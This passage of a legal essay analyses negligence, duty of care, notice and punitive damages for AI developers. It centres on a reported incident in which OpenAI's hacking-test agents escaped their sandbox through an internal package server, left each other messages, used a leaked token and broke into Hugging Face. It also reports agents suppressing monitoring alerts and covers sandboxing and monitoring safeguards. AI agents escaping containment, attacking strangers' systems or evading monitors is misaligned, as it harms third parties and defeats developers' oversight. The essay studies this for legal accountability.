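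If the enabling argument fails, the claimant needs a special relationship, and the best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The comparison with a chatbot company is strained because the company has never met most of its millions of users, although some users confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist.

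Courts are now hearing versions of this argument. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reported in May that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025 was suing OpenAI. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would produce the most victims. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

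That argument would be stronger in California. Florida's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, which gives the widow a way to sue over the product without showing that OpenAI should have warned anybody. OpenAI also seems to be raising a First Amendment defence, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply to one. The court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026.

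The claims over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are closer to *Tarasoff*, because they concern what OpenAI's staff allegedly knew. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about messages that staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Even if that is true, the claims may be weakened by *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because the threat did not target an identifiable person.

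The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI may never produce a ruling on duty. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports dozens of motions to dismiss, and *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that any legal action belongs in British Columbia. A judge who accepted that argument would not need to decide what OpenAI owed the victims. In December, a federal judge ordered the release of the gunman's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, but that dispute was about confidentiality, according to *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (The Answer San Diego) reports that a federal judge refused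 to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit. OpenAI's motion in that case relied on a similar case in state court, so the refusal does not settle the question of duty either.

A hacking case would differ from the shootings in ways that mostly help the victim. OpenAI did not supply the gunmen's weapons, but a user who orders an online agent to break into a company typically relies on the developer's computers for every step, so the developer can watch the attack and stop it. Freedom of speech is also harder to use as a defence for a break-in. But courts are more willing to find a duty when people have died than when a company has lost data. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot stop a later attack, so a claim against it would have to be based on its decision to publish.

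### English law

English courts also treat causing harm differently from failing to prevent it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied that distinction to AI in a legal statement drafted by Lavy and colleagues. The Taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), four days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

For autonomous attacks, the Taskforce's view favours victims. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as considering it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous harms, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome would depend largely on what the system could do, how independently it acted, and how much supervision it had or should have had. Freshfields discusses this conclusion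 under causation, so the Taskforce may have taken the duty of care for granted. However, A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's concern that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the existing law, which is hard to reconcile with "highly likely".

The Taskforce is more cautious about holding developers of general-purpose models liable. It thinks they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm or, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, for harm from "insufficiently tested" uses. That phrase probably refers to a business putting a general model to a use nobody has properly tried, although a literal reading could benefit a developer that tests too little. Neither limit fits a hacking test, because the developer itself chooses the use.

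The Taskforce compares a developer whose model is misused by a criminal to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when they do. There are exceptions for obviously dangerous AI and for developers that could and should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it built a system without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm that misuse could cause. It expects such cases to be rare, and the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be.

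A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread harm. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a company owed a duty of care when it sold a ship for scrap knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably break it up in dangerous conditions. The decision only allowed the claim to continue, so it gives modest support for a duty on developers.

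The closest English case to an escape is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a detention centre for young offenders, were staying on an island, supervised by three officers. One night, while the officers slept, the boys took a yacht and damaged another belonging to the Dorset Yacht Company. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the company a duty, even though the boys had chosen to take the boat. The officers had control of the boys, and taking a boat was the obvious way to leave the island. Lord Reid answered the objection that liability would make officers too timid by saying that public servants were "made of sterner stuff".

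In some respects a developer is in a weaker position to deny a duty of care than the Home Office was. The yacht company could have sued the boys, whereas a victim cannot sue an AI system. The Home Office also had not created the boys or set them the task of breaking into things, and its public duty to rehabilitate them required giving them some freedom.

Lord Diplock confined the duty to people near the island whose property the boys were likely to steal or damage while getting away, and he excluded crimes they might commit later elsewhere. The analogy fails here, because an agent on the internet can reach a server in another country as easily as one in the next room. A duty based on location would be owed to everyone online or to no one. A court could perhaps ask instead whose systems an escaped agent was likely to attack. Hugging Face would qualify, because it stores AI models and data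 and the agents were looking for clues about an AI test. The company that Anthropic's model attacked because a fictional target shared its name would find it harder to show that it was a likely target.

### The case against a duty

Fear of unlimited liability is an old objection to new duties, and AI makes it more serious. A worm that escaped from a test could damage millions of computers in a day, and the developer could not have identified the owners in advance, agreed terms with them or priced the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or socially undesirable. English courts are similarly reluctant to find a duty to an open-ended class of people. But denying a duty for this reason would mean that developers owed less care the more damage their systems could do.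 A court could instead limit the duty to the owners of systems that the agent entered, much as the court in *Kesner* limited the asbestos duty to members of the workers' households.

Developers can also point out that they cannot separate the ability to attack from the ability to defend, because a model that finds a flaw in a program helps the program's owner to repair it and a criminal to exploit it. If every developer of a capable coding model owed a duty to everyone with a computer, useful models might arrive later, cost more or be less capable. This is a strong argument against liability for misuse of a released model with reasonable filters, but it hardly applies to a test in which the developer has removed the filters and told the agents to hack.

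A harder objection to answer is that a duty of care could discourage security testing. Tests show what a model can do, but they also create records that a claimant would use against the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society relies on them to find. Anthropic, for example, discovered its intrusions by searching its own records, and a developer whose lawyers feared a duty to strangers might never have run that search. A duty of reasonable care partly answers the objection because it leaves a careful tester free of liability, but a developer cannot be sure that a jury, looking back after an attack, will agree that it was careful.

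Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. He would have courts extend the duty to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. To counter the disincentive to investigate risks, he wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure that developers do so properly.

This leads to the argument that regulation would work better than lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. A regulator can require a secure sandbox before anything escapes, while a lawsuit comes afterwards and may take years. Most claims also settle without a ruling, and no developer can pay more than it is worth.

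But judges have to decide cases under existing rules. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed enforceable containment, a power to stop dangerous work, and liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* had criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and argued that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The developer is almost always best able to prevent harm during its own tests.

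Developers could still owe a duty of care even if AI were regulated. Unless the legislature decides otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

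## What counts as notice, and how does it raise the level of fault?

Once a judge finds that a developer owed a duty of care, its level of fault depends largely on what it knew before the attack. Running an insecure test may be ordinary negligence if staff should have spotted the danger but did not. If a senior executive knew that agents had already escaped and carried on anyway, the same test may justify punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

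### From general to specific warnings

The more closely a warning matches what later happened, the more it counts. General knowledge that AI models can hack is the weakest kind of notice, because every developer has it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A developer that knows this cannot call an attack unthinkable, but it still does not know which sandbox will fail.

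Another company's incident gives slightly more specific notice if the developer runs similar tests. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so, then also found its own way onto the wider internet, though it broke into no outside company. A rival that heard about this could still believe its own sandbox was better. The same article describes research in which coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, escaped sandboxes by getting trusted software outside to run code for them. That is closer to what OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory, and it involved one of OpenAI's own products, so the date OpenAI's security staff learned of it would matter.

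A developer's capability tests, and the system cards in which it publishes the results, are good evidence that it knew a particular model could attack, but they may reveal little about the model's tendency to do so without instructions. Training records can be more useful on that point. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the more severe forms of unauthorised communication had also become more common. The review used monitors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so a jury would have to ask what the monitors available in May or June would have found. If those monitors would have found the same trends, there is a good argument that OpenAI had constructive notice of them.

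Warnings from staff or outsiders can be precise or vague. An engineer who reports that agents can reach the internet through the package server has told the company almost exactly what to fix. A public official may know less about the technology but is harder to ignore. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general warned that OpenAI's inability to control its products might pose an imminent risk of "substantial and irreparable harm". The letter came too late to be notice of the July attack, but a lawyer for the victim of any later attack would want to show it to a jury as evidence of notice.

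Near misses in the same test environment are usually the most specific warnings, because they show that similar agents can get through the same barrier. OpenAI had several, including one that involved Hugging Face, the eventual victim. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 13 May, about eight weeks before the break-in, an agent with permitted web access searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file and tried to get it with a user's exposed credential. But a near miss is actual notice only if somebody sees it, and OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed this one at the time.

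### The kind of harm and its exact course

OpenAI could argue that it had no notice of the flaw its agents used in July. In May the agents had tricked Artifactory into sending requests to the internet for them, and in June they gained administrator rights through a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. In July they found what OpenAI calls "a separate, previously unknown vulnerability", which nobody at OpenAI could have named in advance.

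Most state courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable when a jury considers breach, according to Abungu (2026) in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous agents. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

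Courts ask a similar question when they decide how far liability should extend, an issue American lawyers call proximate cause. The injury must be of the same general kind as the defendant should have foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case that Abungu cites, workmen left an open manhole in Edinburgh surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though an explosion was not.

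For Hugging Face, the relevant risk is probably that agents under test would reach the internet through the package server and break into somebody's computers. The particular software flaw should not matter. But a claimant cannot describe the risk as broadly as "something going wrong with AI", or every accident would be foreseeable. A developer who knows that its agents leave each other messages does not necessarily know that they will attack a stranger. Knowing that they have used the internet without permission is closer to notice of that risk, although an agent that does so may only read a public web page.

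Precise warnings also affect what a reasonable developer would have done. Juries consider how likely the harm was, how serious it could be and what precautions were available. A report that agents are escaping through Artifactory makes another escape seem more likely, and the developer then knows where to look. It also makes a claim of ignorance less believable, which matters for the more serious levels of fault.

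### Abungu's case for relaxing foreseeability

Abungu worries that developers will defeat claims by arguing that nobody could have predicted how an agent would cause harm. In the article's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Abungu thinks this argument could succeed in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts closely before finding a duty of care, so the family's case might never reach a jury. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists.

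Under the proposed solution, judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care would treat a broad category of harm as foreseeable. The category would include any personal injury caused by an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against human intentions). The developer could still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care or that the particular injury was too remote.

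Abungu justifies this with what the article calls abstraction choices. Developers choose complex models over simpler, more transparent ones, such as decision trees, because the complex models perform better. They also choose to let agents work out their own steps. On this view, unpredictability results from developers' design choices, so letting them use it as an excuse would be unfair.

This argument is only partly convincing. A decision tree cannot do what an AI agent does, and Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits. The developer is therefore often choosing whether to build a capable agent at all, and choosing to build one is a weak basis for blame if society also wants the agent. The argument works better for narrower decisions. OpenAI did not have to train a model to be unusually persistent, and it could have monitored the written reasoning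 of the agents taking its hacking tests.

One of those agents wrote in its reasoning that it and others were "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", where HF meant Hugging Face. A person could understand that sentence without knowing how neural networks work.

It is also unclear how often developers will use the defence that worries Abungu. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had answered a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it had released something it could not make safe.

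Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two scholars whom Abungu discusses, object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages and that compensating injured people is a goal in itself. That is a fair answer, but it means the proposal mostly affects which claimants reach a jury. They would still have to show the jury what the developer knew or should have known.

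Abungu's proposal would do little for victims of hacking because it covers only personal injury and excludes purely economic loss. The reason given is that the law has long given people's bodies and minds special protection. But a developer's design choices are the same whether its agent injures a patient or copies a database, so the restriction looks more like a way to keep liability manageable than a consequence of the argument. California judges already consider the whole category of careless conduct when deciding whether a duty exists, so claimants there have much of what Abungu wants.

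### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know things only through the people who work for it. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a principal, such as an employer, as having notice of whatever its representative knows and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on. Under that rule, OpenAI probably had notice of the forbidden internet access when the team saw it in late May, even if no executive heard about it. OpenAI probably also had notice of the scanning that on-call staff investigated on 27 June, because responding to such alerts was their job.

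OpenAI could reply that a researcher who notices something odd in a test has no obligation to report it to the security department. That argument might work for the message board, which could have looked like a curiosity, but it is much weaker for agents getting onto the internet from a test meant to keep them offline.

The AI agents' written reasoning was on OpenAI's systems, so it can support constructive notice if a reasonable developer would have read it or had software check it. But the agents are not legal persons, and it would be a considerable stretch to treat what one of them wrote as something OpenAI knew.

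### Gross negligence and malice

Constructive notice is enough for ordinary negligence. Gross negligence requires an extreme departure from proper care. Two California appeals from 2015, both against the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, show how failing to follow a specific warning can meet that standard. In *Jimenez*, a woman fell backwards off a treadmill and hit her head on another machine. The manufacturer's manual called for six feet of clear space behind the treadmill, and the gym had left less than four. The court held that a jury could find gross negligence. In *Grebing*, a man was hurt when a clip on an exercise machine failed, but the gym had a system for inspecting and maintaining its equipment. The court held that this was not gross negligence, even if the system had failed to protect him.

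OpenAI's conduct has something in common with both cases. The company continued a test after tracing suspicious activity to it, which is similar to ignoring the manual. But it also took Artifactory offline on 5 July, removed shared credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, and these repairs are similar to the inspections. A jury could consider them inadequate and still decide they were too substantial for a finding of gross negligence.

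Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages only if the claimant proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes intending to injure the claimant, which is unlikely in a failed test. It also includes "despicable conduct" done with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Because the definition covers rights as well as safety, the claimant need not have been physically injured.

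In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that conscious disregard means being aware of the probable dangerous consequences of one's conduct and deliberately failing to avoid them. Someone who should have known of the danger but did not is careless rather than malicious. In 1987 the legislature raised the standard of proof and added the word "despicable", so a claimant must now show contemptible behaviour as well as awareness.

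For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, or have authorised or approved an employee's malicious act. According to *White v. Ultramar* (1999), a managing agent is an employee with substantial independent authority whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. Job titles are not decisive. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a manager responsible for eight shops and at least 65 employees qualified.

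This requirement could be the biggest obstacle to punitive damages over the Hugging Face attack. By OpenAI's account, the most specific warnings reached an unnamed team and on-call responders, who may not have made corporate policy. OpenAI's leaders presumably knew that its models were good at hacking and that the company tested them without filters, but this knowledge was much more general. OpenAI's statement that the message board was not apparent to the leaders handling the 5 July incident therefore helps the company on this point.

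A claimant would struggle to overcome the problem by combining what different employees knew. In *Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing* (2021), a California appeal court struck out $15 million in punitive damages against a supplier of asbestos-cement pipe because the evidence did not show malice by an officer, director or managing agent. The claimant may do better to look for a senior decision that applied to every test, such as the decision not to monitor the agents' reasoning during the hacking tests. But the claimant would have to prove that whoever made that decision, or kept it in place, knew that harm was probable.

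English courts award punitive damages, which they call exemplary damages, much less readily. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), they have generally reserved them for oppressive acts by public officials and for wrongs calculated to earn more than the compensation would cost. Parliament can also authorise them by statute. A developer that consciously took a risk with strangers' computers would not fall into these categories unless a claimant could show that it had calculated that it would profit from the wrong.

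### The warnings in OpenAI's timeline

OpenAI's own chronology shows how the possible level of fault changes with the evidence. The last column gives the most serious finding a judge or jury could plausibly make in California, assuming the developer owed a duty and its failure caused harm. No court has made any of these findings, and most would need more evidence than OpenAI has published.

| Date in 2026 | What was known or recorded | By whom | Highest fault a fact-finder could infer |
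|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent had tried to escape through Artifactory, others were leaving notes there, and one had tried a Hugging Face user's credential | Nobody that OpenAI identifies, though it later found the records | Ordinary negligence, if reasonable monitoring would have found these events |
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had gained forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Ordinary negligence; gross negligence if the team understood the danger and nobody acted |
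| 27 June | Agents in the hacking test were scanning the research network and using Artifactory to communicate and move through it | On-call responders, who advised that the test need not stop | Gross negligence, though the investigation counts in OpenAI's favour |
| 5–7 July | Someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory; OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests | Incident responders and at least some of their leaders | Gross negligence; malice only if a senior decision-maker knew that another escape and attack were probable |
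| 8–13 July | Network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but it found a way round | Nobody that OpenAI identifies | Ordinary negligence for failing to notice; more only if new evidence shows that staff knew |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had reported an attack by autonomous AI agents | OpenAI staff, who contacted it as a customer | Ordinary negligence, if a careful developer would have checked its own tests |
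| 19–20 July | An alert led to OpenAI's own agents, and then to Hugging Face | Responders, and then the company's leadership | Little further fault for the Hugging Face attack, which was over |
| From 4 August | State attorneys general had warned of serious further harm | OpenAI, to which they addressed the letter | Malice in a new attack, if senior staff knowingly left the same danger in place |

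The entries for 5–7 July are the hardest to judge. OpenAI's leaders knew about a serious compromise of the service that connected the sandbox to the internet. They may not have known that agents had already used it to get out of the sandbox, or that the on-call staff had linked it to the hacking test a week earlier. Restarting within two days looks reckless if they did know, but if they did not, the repairs suggest they wrongly thought they had dealt with the problem.

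According to the Attorney General, OpenAI replied that it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own alert on 19 July, but Willison suggests in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that both could be true if OpenAI was already investigating its agents and learned whom they had attacked when it talked to Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

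The reply is a good defence to the charge that OpenAI knowingly let the attack on Hugging Face continue, but it does not address what staff had seen in May and June. It may even help prove negligence, since a developer that learns of an attack by its own agents only from the victim was probably not watching them closely enough.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. This leaves open whether OpenAI was aware of the signs or failed to notice them, which may be mere negligence. A public-interest nonprofit goes further in a separate California lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The state does not need to prove malice to obtain the remedies listed in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*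 (2026): court orders, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits. Its case may therefore end without a finding on conscious disregard.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's complaint that the state was singling out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The complaint may be reasonable as a matter of fairness, but a danger that every major lab has identified is foreseeable.

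OpenAI would find it harder to defend its conduct after another attack. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. According to the complaint as Boone describes it, OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that knows this cannot treat a lack of alerts alone as proof that its agents are behaving.

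### Ford and Tesla

Two cases about cars show when warnings to a manufacturer can justify punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had shown that a rear impact at about 20 miles an hour could puncture the fuel tank. There was evidence that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at much higher speeds.

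The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduction. A former Ford executive had testified that the company's most senior managers approved production even though they knew about the danger and cheap ways to fix it. OpenAI's near misses resemble Ford's crash tests, but so far there is no comparable public evidence of what its senior managers knew. Grimshaw also won before the 1987 changes to section 3294, which would make a case with the same evidence harder to win now.

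In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), important warnings came from outside the company. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention.

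In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash, even though the driver admitted being distracted. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. The case suggests that a regulator's recommendations can be powerful evidence when a company has had two years to act on them, so developers have reason to take the attorneys general's letter seriously.

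Unlike California, Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence, but its statute defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard or indifference to life, safety or rights. That is closer to what California calls malice than to what it calls gross negligence.

Both car cases also involved a death and severe injuries. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court treated causing physical harm as more blameworthy than causing economic harm. It added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A company that spent $1 million cleaning up after an AI agent's attack could therefore rarely expect more than $9 million in punitive damages, however much the developer knew.

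### The incentive not to look

Ford's crash tests counted against it with the jury, and a company that had never tested the fuel tank might have looked less culpable. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives companies a reason not to investigate. The disincentive applies to evidence that a model caused the harm as well as to evidence that its developer knew of the danger. In other dangerous industries, regulators can require tests and disclosures from manufacturers. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to stay ignorant is probably stronger in AI because no comparable regime exists.

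The problem affects how developers release models as well as how they test them. A developer that provides a model through its own servers can record what users do with it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim of an attack may never prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore encourage developers to choose the riskier form of release, although Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence the developer must also consider whether a jury would find that choice careless.

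Constructive notice is the law's main response to developers that avoid looking for dangers. It treats them as knowing what reasonable checks would have revealed. This removes much of the advantage of not looking for ordinary negligence and perhaps gross negligence, but not for malice, which requires actual awareness. A developer that avoids learning about a danger may still have to compensate the victim, but it has a better chance of escaping punitive damages than one that investigated and then did too little.

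Wilful blindness covers part of that gap. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without mentioning the copying. The United States Supreme Court treated the company as having known that it was inducing patent infringement. The court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A California court could apply similar reasoning to a developer whose managers suspected that agents were escaping and ordered staff not to examine the logs. That reasoning would not apply to managers who never thought about the question, or who left monitoring out of a test because it was expensive.

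Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and make a developer that loses a negligence case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. Staying ignorant would then cost a developer more than finding out, at least in cases that reach judgment. He doubts that this would be enough. One practical reason to agree is that the extra damages would depend on a victim suing and winning, and a victim may not even notice the intrusion, as Anthropic's cases show.

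## Which safeguards does reasonable care require?

A developer that knew its agents might attack strangers is negligent only if a reasonable developer would have done more to prevent such attacks. The claimant must therefore identify a specific precaution, such as a stronger sandbox, and persuade the jury that omitting it was careless. The law does not require every possible precaution, because eliminating all risk would mean running no hacking tests.

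### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours and could have called for help in time if he had been aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Because the harbor was busy, Hand thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

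Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend $2 million on a sandbox that would reliably prevent an escape during a year of testing, and that an escape would cost strangers $100 million. If the chance of an escape is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, a quarter of the sandbox's cost, so reasonable care does not require the sandbox. It would require it if the chance were above 2 per cent, because the expected loss would then exceed the sandbox's cost. If staff later report that agents have reached the internet through the package server, and the chance rises to 5 per cent, the expected loss becomes $5 million and the developer has to buy the sandbox.

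Few precautions are completely reliable, so the proper test is whether a precaution reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. After the warning, a sandbox that stopped half of all escapes would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million and still be worth buying. If it stopped only a third, the reduction would be about $1.7 million, which is less than the sandbox would cost.

The formula is easy to calculate, but nobody knows the real numbers to put into it. There is no long record of AI agents escaping from tests, as there is of barges breaking loose, and a jury has to estimate how likely the attack was beforehand, already knowing that it happened. The formula also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 million the same as a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $50 billion, although the second loss could ruin thousands of businesses and exceed what the developer could pay. It also weighs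 the developer's savings against strangers' losses as if the same person bore both, whereas many people would expect more care from a company that puts others at risk for its own benefit.

California judges ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, rather than giving them the Hand formula. Lawyers use the formula's three quantities to argue about the answer: the probability of harm, its severity, and the burden of preventing it. English courts weigh much the same factors without using a formula.

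### The cost and effect of each precaution

Fully isolating the sandbox would probably have done the most to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Staff could have copied the software packages the agents needed into the sandbox beforehand and cut the agents' connection to Artifactory, their route to the internet. OpenAI has responded that it tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that it should have fixed those flaws, but a weaker answer to the claim that it should not have let hacking agents use an internet-connected service at all.

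In its technical report, OpenAI advises other organisations never to assume that a single control will hold. It also calls isolation and "least privilege" (giving each user only the access it needs) fundamentals of security. A claimant would quote that advice against OpenAI, because it had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credentials, which let them build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

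Isolation takes engineering work and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model, was still on hold while staff moved it to stricter environments. But OpenAI was rebuilding the systems behind a large part of its research. Isolating one hacking test would presumably have taken far less money and time, and a claimant would want the jury to make that comparison.

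Live monitoring can catch an escape even if nobody foresaw the flaw that allowed it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work they monitor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test uses $500,000 of computing, so monitoring it costs $100,000. If an escape would cost strangers $100 million, monitoring is worth the money if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than a tenth of a percentage point. At the original 0.5 per cent risk, that means stopping more than one escape in five. A developer could therefore be negligent for leaving out a cheap monitor before it had received any warning, even though reasonable care did not yet require the expensive sandbox.

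A monitor is little use unless somebody acts on its alerts. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June had an alert, but they also needed a clear rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since begun to specify who can halt a run and who can approve a restart, and it is working on a system that would end tests automatically if staff did not answer an alert. Such rules are easy to write, but they disrupt research if false alarms are frequent. A developer might therefore reasonably demand more evidence before stopping a month-long training run than before stopping a test it can repeat.

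Keeping misuse filters on during a hacking test would largely defeat its purpose, because the test would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI found that its product filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But OpenAI had also left out other safeguards. Its products give models standing instructions to stay within bounds, and one optional feature has a second model review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the rate at which agents taking ExploitGym attacked systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

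These safeguards mainly affect where an agent attacks, so the need to measure its hacking ability is not an obvious reason to remove them. OpenAI could reply that the same instructions might make a model less persistent and lower its score. An expert could test this by running ExploitGym with and without the instructions.

OpenAI could also have changed the test. OpenAI says it let some agents reason far more than its products permit, to measure their maximum ability. Limiting the time agents spent on tasks that none of its models had ever solved would probably have reduced the use of forbidden methods and lost little information.

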